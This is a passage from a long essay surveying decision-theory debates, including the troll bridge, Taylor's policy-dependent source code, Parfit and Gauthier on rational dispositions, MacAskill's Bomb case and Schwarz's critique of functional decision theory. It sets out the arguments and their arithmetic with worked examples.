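Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It then expects −10 from crossing, so if it crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove it, and it doesn't cross. It would do the same if being blown up were worth only −0.000001, however sure it was that its logic was sound. The agent is certain that crossing would end badly, so it isn't weighing a small risk against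 a benefit.

Demski calls this "the real smoking lesion". The agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a symptom of a fault in its reasoning, much as Eve refuses to smoke because smoking would be a symptom of the lesion. He thinks proof-based choice is essentially a version of EDT. In both, an agent evaluates an act by adding it to what it knows and seeing what follows, as if it had observed the act.

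A commenter replied that such reasoning seems sane for an agent that acts only on proofs and faces a troll who blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. To cross, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea, and so that its own logic is consistent. But a system like Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the bridge would blow up. Demski compared the agent to a chess player, who has to work out what would follow from a move to know whether it is bad. If she assumes that she would make the move only if she had gone mad, and would then play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move only because she was already going to reject it.

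Taylor links proof-based choice to a view she calls *counterfactual nonrealism*, on which there is no fact about what would have happened if her robot had done Y. Before choosing, the robot is uncertain what it will do and can ask what would follow from each act. Once it knows that A outputs X, every statement beginning "if A outputs Y" is trivially true, so neither the robot nor a better-informed onlooker can use these statements to judge whether X was a good choice.

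### Supposing that it had read different code

Taylor's alternative is policy-dependent source code. One program can't implement two different policies, so if the robot had been disposed to do Y on reading "A", its code would have been some other program, say B, and the robot would have read "B". The mistake was to imagine the robot acting differently after reading the same code. To consider doing Y, the robot only needs to suppose that it runs B, not that A outputs Y.

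The results for the five-and-ten problem are slightly odd. Let A be a program that takes the $10 whatever code the robot reads, and assume that the robot always reads its own code correctly.

| Policy | Robot's code | What the robot takes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 whatever it reads | A | $10 |
| Take the $5 on reading "A", otherwise the $10 | Not A | $10 |
| Take the $10 on reading "A", otherwise the $5 | Not A | $5 |
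| Take the $5 whatever it reads | Not A | $5 |

A robot with the second policy never takes the $5. The policy prescribes taking it on reading "A", but the robot doesn't run A, so it never reads "A". The effect of changing one entry in a policy depends on the other entries, so the robot has to compare whole policies, and Taylor regards UDT as the natural theory to go with her view.

Taylor's view also deals with the spurious proof, which relies on A not taking the $10. An agent that accepts her view believes that if it took the $10, its code would be something other than A, so a proof about A wouldn't stop it from considering the $10. Taylor concludes that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule. She is less sure about the troll's bridge, where the result depends on how the agent specifies the alternative code.

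In return, Taylor gives up the ordinary assumption that what an agent sees now depends only on what it did earlier. On her view, what the robot reads at noon depends on what it would do at one o'clock. The forecast in Newcomb's problem also depends on a later act, but for Taylor's robot this dependence applies to every choice it makes after reading its code.

Taylor's view can affect which act the agent chooses, whereas the similar reply in Casper's thread described only what an act reveals about an agent's code.

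### Taylor and Demski on the luckier self

Demski replied to Taylor that this seems only to move the difficulty further back. If the robot's code had been B, that code would conflict with the process by which programmers wrote A. Taylor answered that the programmers would then have written B, so something about that process would have been different too. The differences could go back to the initial conditions of the universe, its laws, or some random event.

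This led Demski to a stronger objection. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between left and right. Left has always paid $10, and right would pay $5. To consider going right, the agent has to imagine having code that goes right despite this record. In the most probable world where someone gave it such code, right may usually pay $100, unlike in the real one. If so, the agent goes right and gets $5 instead of $10.

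Taylor agreed this was a problem, but thought logical counterfactuals had it too. If an agent knows that its code always picks the best option, and going left is obviously best, it is already strange to suppose that this code goes right. It would be more reasonable to conclude that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser.

Demski then made the example more precise by imagining a series of possible selves, each with an exception written into its code. Self number N goes right once it has taken at least N turns and has gone right on at most 1/N of them. The worlds that produce such selves are rather wild, and perhaps one in ten is far better than the real world. We should therefore expect about one of the first ten selves to live in such a world, and suppose it is number 10. Whenever the real agent has taken at least ten turns and gone right on at most a tenth of them, it goes right again, because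 self 10 would do so and going left would prove that the agent isn't self 10.

Going right puts its share of right turns above the threshold, so it goes left until the share falls back to a tenth. In the long run, it goes right about once in ten turns and averages 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $5 = $9.50, although it could easily have learned to get $10 every time. Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, and Taylor hadn't specified a full decision procedure that would determine this.

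In her reply, Taylor distinguishes between the goal an agent thinks it has and the goal its behaviour serves. An agent might believe that it maximises a utility function U, which favours left, and consider a policy of going right on the tenth turn. It could suppose that going right maximises U, that it is maximising something else, or that it isn't a maximiser at all. An agent using logical counterfactuals has to suppose the first, which Taylor considers the strangest of the three.

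She conceded that the other two could also cause problems, because the more odd exceptions an agent makes, the stronger the evidence that an unusual process produced it. She noted that this resembles the smoking lesion, and expected her view to have "a lot in common with EDT", because both treat the sort of agent one is as a consequence of one's policy. Demski then found the view more plausible, but still thought his objection would defeat it.

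Taylor's reply explains why the agent might imagine an unusual world, but Demski asked why good things about that world should count in favour of going right. Taylor may be right that a maximiser choosing the worse option is the strangest of the three possibilities, but an agent can still use a supposition it finds strange to compare two acts fairly, as Fiona does when she changes the output and keeps the payoffs the same.

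### Why common causes return

On Taylor's view, code has a history, and whatever shaped that history may also have shaped the payoffs. Suppose two companies have built equal numbers of robots. One of them gives each of its robots a $100 deposit, and the other gives nothing. In the five-and-ten problem, 90% of the generous company's robots take the $5, and 10% of the other company's do. A robot that lets its supposed code determine its likely builder calculates

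take the $5: 0.9 × $100 + $5 = $95

take the $10: 0.1 × $100 + $10 = $20

It takes the $5, even though this doesn't affect the deposit. An EDT agent that doesn't know which company built it would make the same mistake, and so would Petra. But an EDT agent that does know takes the $10, because its act then gives it no further evidence about the deposit.

The robot can't use this defence as easily. Taylor intends her agent to reason fully about logic, but to evaluate policies as if it hadn't observed anything, as UDT does. It may have read its builder's name on its casing, but if it had run different code, it might have read a different name. Fiona takes the $10 whether or not she knows who built her, because the deposit doesn't depend on the output of her function.

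### Which other code?

The robot might avoid the mistake by imagining a smaller change. A commenter on Taylor's post proposed A′, a program exactly like A except that it does Y in this one situation. If the robot assumes that the same company would have built it with either program, each company is 50% likely in both cases:

take the $5: 0.5 × $100 + $5 = $55

take the $10: 0.5 × $100 + $10 = $60

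Now it takes the $10. Taylor accepted A′ as one way of applying her view, the one that changes the code as little as possible, but her view doesn't require B to be A′. Another commenter objected that many programs do Y, so "the robot would have had different code" doesn't settle what else would have been different. Taylor agreed. She thought the choice of program makes no difference in most decision problems, and that in some cases the agent can assume a particular family of programs, but she acknowledged that this left theoretical problems.

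In the case of the two companies, the choice of program decides which bill the robot takes. Choosing A′ also leaves open how the robot came to run it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the answer again depends on whether the players imagine a programmer writing A′ before the copying or editing only one copy afterwards. To get sensible answers in both problems, the robot has to imagine that its original programmers wrote a different line but were otherwise the same. This supposition is close to Casper's test. It gives up a fully consistent history, since the programmers presumably had reasons for the line they wrote.

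Philosophers face a similar choice with ordinary human acts. Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, describes two attractive ideas about what would have been true if you had chosen differently: no law of nature would have been violated, and the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same. If the laws are deterministic, the two seem incompatible. Gallow argues that both can be true, though Schwarz isn't convinced. Taylor keeps the laws and lets the past vary, which produces both the lucky self and the $100 deposit.

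### Where Taylor and Demski went next

Taylor later moved back towards counterfactual nonrealism. She modelled the five-and-ten problem in *linear logic*, in which using a premise can use it up, just as spending a dollar does. The agent begins with one "start" token, which it can exchange for either $5 or $10 but not both. It can infer what its code outputs only after the exchange, so it can't prove beforehand that either option is impossible. By then, Taylor was more worried about policy-dependent source code, because it requires a collection of deterministic universes instead of just one.

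In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from April 2021, Demski moved closer to EDT, arguing that an agent's expectations about what would happen if it took an action should equal its expectations conditional on taking it. Otherwise, he says, someone could offer the agent a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. But he still thinks EDT goes wrong at the troll's bridge, so he proposes that the agent shouldn't calculate its expectations about what would happen from its conditional expectations.

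Suppose an agent's conditional expectation for crossing the bridge and the expectation it acts on are both 10. In the troll argument, we assume the agent has proved that crossing leads to −10. Its conditional expectation would then fall to −10, but the expectation it acts on could stay at 10, so it would still cross for an ordinary reason and the troll would leave the bridge alone. The proof therefore fails, and the two expectations actually remain equal. Demski hadn't yet constructed a theory that produces this result in general, and he says none of the post's proposals handles counterfactual mugging.

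## Is the best code to have also the code that chooses rationally?

Even if a designer could solve all the problems with logical counterfactuals and identify the program that would earn an agent the most, we could still ask whether an agent running that program chooses rationally. Philosophers argued about this question in terms of dispositions well before anyone on LessWrong put it in terms of source code.

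### Can a rational disposition lead to irrational acts?

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines a robber who threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Giving in might not save them, because the robber may kill everyone anyway to lower his risk of arrest. The man has a drug that will make him briefly insane. If the robber sees him take it, threats become pointless, and the robber has less to fear from someone who can't call the police. So it is rational to take the drug. But while it lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This does nothing to convince the robber, who already knows how the drug works. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition to act this way and irrational to act on it.

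His opponent was the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, adapts a story from Hume about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's a week later, and both do better if they harvest together. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour knows this and is a good judge of sincerity. He will help only if the farmer sincerely assures him that he will return the help.

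If the farmer judges each act only by its consequences, he knows he won't return the help. He can't sincerely say that he will, so he harvests alone. Gauthier proposes evaluating whole courses of action instead. The farmer would benefit most from giving a sincere assurance and then breaking it, but nobody can choose that course as a whole, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to keep it. The best course he can choose is to give the assurance and keep it. According to Gauthier, that gives him sufficient reason to help when the time comes, even though helping then takes effort and gains him nothing.

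The farmer is in much the same position as the traveller at the cash machine, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* lists Gauthier among those who had proposed ideas related to FDT. But Fiona would pay even if she had given no assurance and the driver had only read her face.

Parfit tests Gauthier's view with threats instead of promises. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. The first keeps threatening to set off a bomb, hoping to make the second his slave. The second sensibly protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. But in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless the second hands over a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that is rational to have, it is rational for the second to keep the coconut and die.

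Gauthier once accepted that it is rational to act on the disposition that is best to have, but he later revised his view. Parfit considers three versions of this claim, each with a different condition for when it is rational to act on a disposition.

| It is rational to act on a disposition if | Keep the coconut? | Keep it if the disposition once saved his life? | Keep a promise he could safely break? |
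|---|---|---|---|
| he acquired it because he reasonably believed it would make his life go better | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| he has reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better | No | Yes | Yes |
| he has reason to believe that having it now makes his life go better | No | No | No |

Parfit makes the middle case worse by adding that a rescue party has just landed, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Only the condition in the bottom row lets him give it up, but that condition also lets people break a promise once they have had the benefit, which Gauthier wanted to rule out. Under the same condition, the traveller may refuse to pay, because her disposition to pay was worth a great deal in the desert but at the cash machine does nothing except cost her $1,000.

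Fiona also keeps to dispositions that have turned out badly, but only if the odds were good enough to begin with. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who starts a computer program that will cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly starts it against 0.09% of people who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. Fiona therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand, and loses the million. She would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%. (Yudkowsky and Soares say she would pay at 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they presumably meant 0.11%.)

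Gauthier also argued from the standard view that an act is rational if it can be expected to benefit the agent most. Believing Gauthier's theory would benefit us, so on this view it is rational to believe it, and he concluded that his theory was correct. Parfit reports an objection from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. If the standard view is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it would be rational to believe on that view.

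Kagan's objection also applies to Casper's use of CDT to choose an agent's code. If CDT is correct, the agent facing the boxes should take both. If it isn't, we need some other reason to care which code CDT selects. When a commenter raised a similar worry, Casper replied that he didn't "especially care". The commenter suggested that we should revise our views until they are consistent, and that FDT might survive this revision because it recommends itself while CDT doesn't. Casper answered that no decision theory worth having recommends itself in every situation.

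### A bomb in plain sight

MacAskill's Bomb case, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, resembles the case of the coconut. An agent faces two open boxes and must take one. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so she has no reputation to protect and will never meet another predictor.

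Eve conditions on the bomb she can see. Taking Right costs her $100 and taking Left kills her, so she takes Right, as does a CDT agent. Fiona compares outputs for the input "there is a bomb in Left". If V is the value of her life in dollars, she gets

take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × −V

take Right: about −$100

Left is better unless her life is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴. If she values it at $10 million, the output "Left" costs her a tiny fraction of a cent on average, but here she takes Left and burns.

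This calculation assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. A commenter on MacAskill's post pointed out that the story doesn't specify this. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box, the forecast was about what the real agent would do on seeing an empty box, and she would take Left. The bomb could then be there only because of a mistake, and an updateless agent would take Right like everyone else.

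Casper defends taking Left, provided that the predictor accurately simulated the agent's actual code. He complains that MacAskill doesn't explain what the predictor knew about the agent, or which group of agents the error rate describes. If the predictor did simulate the code accurately, he says, the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and we should ask which code we would want to have when we enter it. Out of 10²⁴ agents whose code takes Left, about one burns and the rest pay nothing, while almost all of the 10²⁴ agents whose code takes Right lose $100. Anyone who doesn't yet know what is in the box should therefore prefer the code that takes Left.

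MacAskill would answer that this agent knows what is in the box, so by his Guaranteed Payoffs principle she should take Right. In a later thread, another critic imagined asking the FDT agent why she was dead if she was so rational.

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* tries to refute MacAskill's objection. In later arguments, defenders of FDT stressed that an agent who takes Left will almost never find a bomb there. One of them said that he would take Right if he ever saw the bomb, because the predictor's model of him must already have done so. This predicts his choice well, since nearly everyone who faces the bomb has code that takes Right, but it doesn't settle what an agent should do. An agent could see the bomb and still take Left, though this would be extremely rare, and MacAskill is asking whether she would be choosing well.

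Demski replied to MacAskill that nobody should state a decision problem without a way of predictably putting agents into it. In Bomb, the error rate is part of that description, so Demski judges the agent by the probabilities from before she looked. MacAskill objects that this standard gives the wrong answer when someone expected to prefer an avocado sandwich but, having tasted both, prefers hummus. He says she should choose hummus. Demski answers that the earlier probabilities are for ranking policies, and the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to like. He is right about the sandwiches, but in that case judging from before or after the tasting leads to the same choice. In Bomb the two standpoints lead to different choices, and his answer gives a critic no new reason to prefer the earlier one.

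### Schwarz's review

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz explains why a paper on FDT by Yudkowsky and Soares did not convince him. He had refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended accepting it after major revisions, but the editors rejected it.

Schwarz calls some of FDT's recommendations "insane". Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and knows she will never be in a similar situation again. Under FDT, she should refuse to pay, because people who would refuse are less likely to face blackmail. Schwarz replies that she can no longer avoid the blackmail. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* likewise describes the debate over such cases as an impasse.

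Schwarz's Procreation case relies on a different feature of FDT. A man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that it would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He also has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose the man's life is worth 100 to him without children and 60 with them, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that there is an 80% chance that his father's decision came from the same function as his own, and that otherwise his father would have had him anyway. FDT then gives

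have children: 60

don't have children: 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20

So he has children and is miserable, while a man who follows CDT stays childless and gets 100. If the designer writes only the son's code, Casper's test gives a different answer from FDT, because changing the son's code doesn't change the father's decision. A designer who writes one program for the whole family has to consider whether the son will exist at all.

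A commenter objected that the story leads to a regress, since the man's grandfather would have needed the same reason to have children, and so on. Schwarz answered that the father need only be likely to have followed FDT. He added that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here. They may be more likely to exist, but whether that counts as doing better is debatable.

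Schwarz also asks why an FDT agent has to suppose something mathematically false. It could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility, because some agents do choose A. This is close to what Petra and Taylor's robot suppose. Supposing this avoids impossible arithmetic, but it also made common causes matter again for Petra and the robot.

If Schwarz were designing an agent, he would change what it cares about and keep CDT. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both players serve one year if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. A player who minds her twin's sentence as much as her own counts a total of two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. Staying silent is therefore never worse for her, and it saves eight years if her twin also stays silent. Similarly, a proud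 man who would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer doesn't need FDT to refuse. Schwarz's agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

### Does the better code earn more?

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case for FDT on how well its followers do. They say it would be great news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They would find it strange if the correct theory of rationality left her worse off.

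According to *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Yudkowsky and Gauthier both start with the agents who end up with the most money and work back to a theory of what is reasonable. The post objects that someone could reward people for honestly believing the conclusion of a fallacious argument, which would make the believers rich without making their reasoning any better.

Yudkowsky and Soares give their own example, "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does very well if a predictor rewards the agents who use it and punishes everyone else. They exclude such cases by comparing theories only on *fair problems*, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to how many boxes the agent takes,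 not to how she decides. Bomb seems fair too, so defenders of FDT can't dismiss it as rigged, but they don't need to, because code that takes Left does better on average.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this definition needs work. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, but Fiona always loses, while Eve might win. Intuitively, Eve should face a copy of herself instead, but they don't know how to find the matching problem for another theory in general.

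Schwarz also finds the words "depends only on" ambiguous. If they refer to evidence, EDT will often outperform FDT, and defenders of EDT will say that this is the right standard. If they refer to what the agent can causally affect, defenders of CDT will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because she can't control what is in the opaque box. Schwarz can "vaguely see" a reading on which FDT earns more in many fair problems, but he thinks that reading is tailored to FDT.

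Everyone agrees that people who take one box usually leave richer, but they disagree about what to compare. Schwarz prefers to compare the theories' results in a given situation, however it came about. With transparent boxes, an agent who sees the million earns more by taking both, so CDT does better by his measure. He concedes that he can't prove his measure is the right one. The earnings argument is a strong reason for a designer to install FDT in an agent that will face such predictors, but it can't persuade someone who thinks the agent's own choice should be judged by the options she still has.

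MacAskill takes EDT and CDT to be theories of which act is right, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are mostly asking which procedure is best to follow. He compares the two questions to chess, where checkmate decides who has won but a good player follows other rules, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He would use CDT to evaluate both acts and procedures. Defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can then be the right act, even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. This is close to Parfit's view, although MacAskill rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" because no single thing is both rational and irrational.

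A later blog post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, makes the distinction more sharply, saying that decision theories aren't about which dispositions are desirable or how to program an AI. A commenter replied that the author was welcome to "define your way to victory". The reply is fair, because FDT is also meant to guide an agent at the moment of choice, and a definition of decision theory can't show that FDT guides her badly.

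### Which predictors will the agent meet?

Even a designer who cares only about results has to know which situations the agent is likely to face. Casper imagines a mind reader who inspects an agent's source code and destroys the agent if it uses a particular decision theory, say FDT. Suppose that being destroyed is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the agent will meet either this mind reader or the driver in the desert. An agent that uses FDT does $979,010 better than one that uses EDT if it meets the driver, and $1,000,000 worse if it meets the mind reader. The designer should therefore install FDT only if drivers are at least slightly more common than mind readers.

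The choice here is about source code, not only policy, because the mind reader could destroy one of two programs that always act alike and spare the other. That makes the problem unfair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, and they accept that no theory outperforms all others in every setting. In the discussion of *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a commenter compared such cases to a tax on being a particular program, which doesn't measure how well the program makes decisions.

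An agent might escape by overwriting its decision theory before the inspection. Casper distinguishes theories that never overwrite themselves from theories that might, but points out that a mind reader could also destroy agents with the second kind of theory. A commenter added that overwriting might not help if the mind reader judges agents by their past behaviour.

The same commenter described a less artificial threat. Some drivers might strand people in the desert, then demand a tenth of their income every year for rescuing them. These drivers gain nothing by stranding a CDT agent, who won't pay once she is safe, so they strand only travellers they expect to pay. Other drivers honestly rescue people who are already stranded.

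Suppose for now that every driver asks for $1,000 and is 99% accurate, and that the dishonest drivers, who strand people, always take them to the city afterwards. Code that pays loses an average of $990 to a dishonest driver, while code that refuses loses nothing. With an honest driver, code that pays does $979,010 better on average. If the traveller can't tell the drivers apart, paying is the better policy unless dishonest drivers are at least about 989 times as common as honest ones.

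A share of someone's income for life could cost far more than $1,000. If the fare is worth $500,000, paying gains $485,000 with an honest driver and loses $495,000 with a dishonest one. The code that pays is then better only if honest drivers are at least slightly more common than dishonest ones.

A traveller who could tell the drivers apart would pay only the honest ones, and nobody would profit from stranding her. This gives dishonest drivers a reason to pose as honest ones. It also gives travellers a reason to look like people who never pay, which would deter honest drivers too. The commenter suspected that CDT might do better in practice if enough predictors behave like this.

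Casper thought this was a hard question about probabilities, not an objection to his framework. He seems right, because an FDT agent with accurate beliefs would refuse to pay if dishonest drivers were common enough. Such an adjustment wouldn't help an agent whom the mind reader punishes for her decision theory however she acts. But until the designer has accurate beliefs about the drivers, she can't tell whether to write code that pays, even if she knows which decision theory is correct.

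### Does the account fit people?

People can't install code in themselves, and a disposition is harder to change than a line of code. Parfit reports Gauthier's argument, made about nuclear deterrence, that someone who thought retaliation irrational couldn't form an intention to retaliate, even if the intention would prevent an attack. She would first have to believe that retaliating was rational. Parfit asks how she could come to believe this about an act that she knows would be pointless and suicidal. People can't easily adopt a belief just because it would be useful, so she might need drugs or hypnosis to do it.

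Other people's predictions are limited too. Gauthier's argument works only if people are "translucent", meaning that they can't always hide their intentions, but translucency reveals much less than readable code would. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes a version of CDT that evaluates policies. Barnett thinks that predictors and simulations matter in principle to humans, but in practice mainly to AI systems, which are far more likely to meet copies of themselves and to have source code that others can read.

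Barnett also distinguishes which decision theory is ideal from which one to program into an AI. A programmer can ignore a problem that her system will never face, but a theory of ideal rationality must still cover it. So Schwarz's claim that Newcomb's problem practically never arises gives a designer a good reason not to worry about it, but doesn't show that taking both boxes is rational.

MacAskill doubts that any of these theories describes the best procedure for a person. He says he follows none of them himself and relies almost entirely on rough rules, because his brain couldn't handle the calculations.

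A person may also care about herself in a way that UDT can't represent. In Bomb, suppose the simulation sees a bomb too, so that she can't tell whether she is the simulation. As in the hitchhiker case, a selfish person has nothing at stake if she is simulated, so she considers only the case in which she is real and takes Right. The commenter who made this point noted that UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", so it makes an agent care equally about her copies. The commenter thought this was a problem if UDT is meant for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values.
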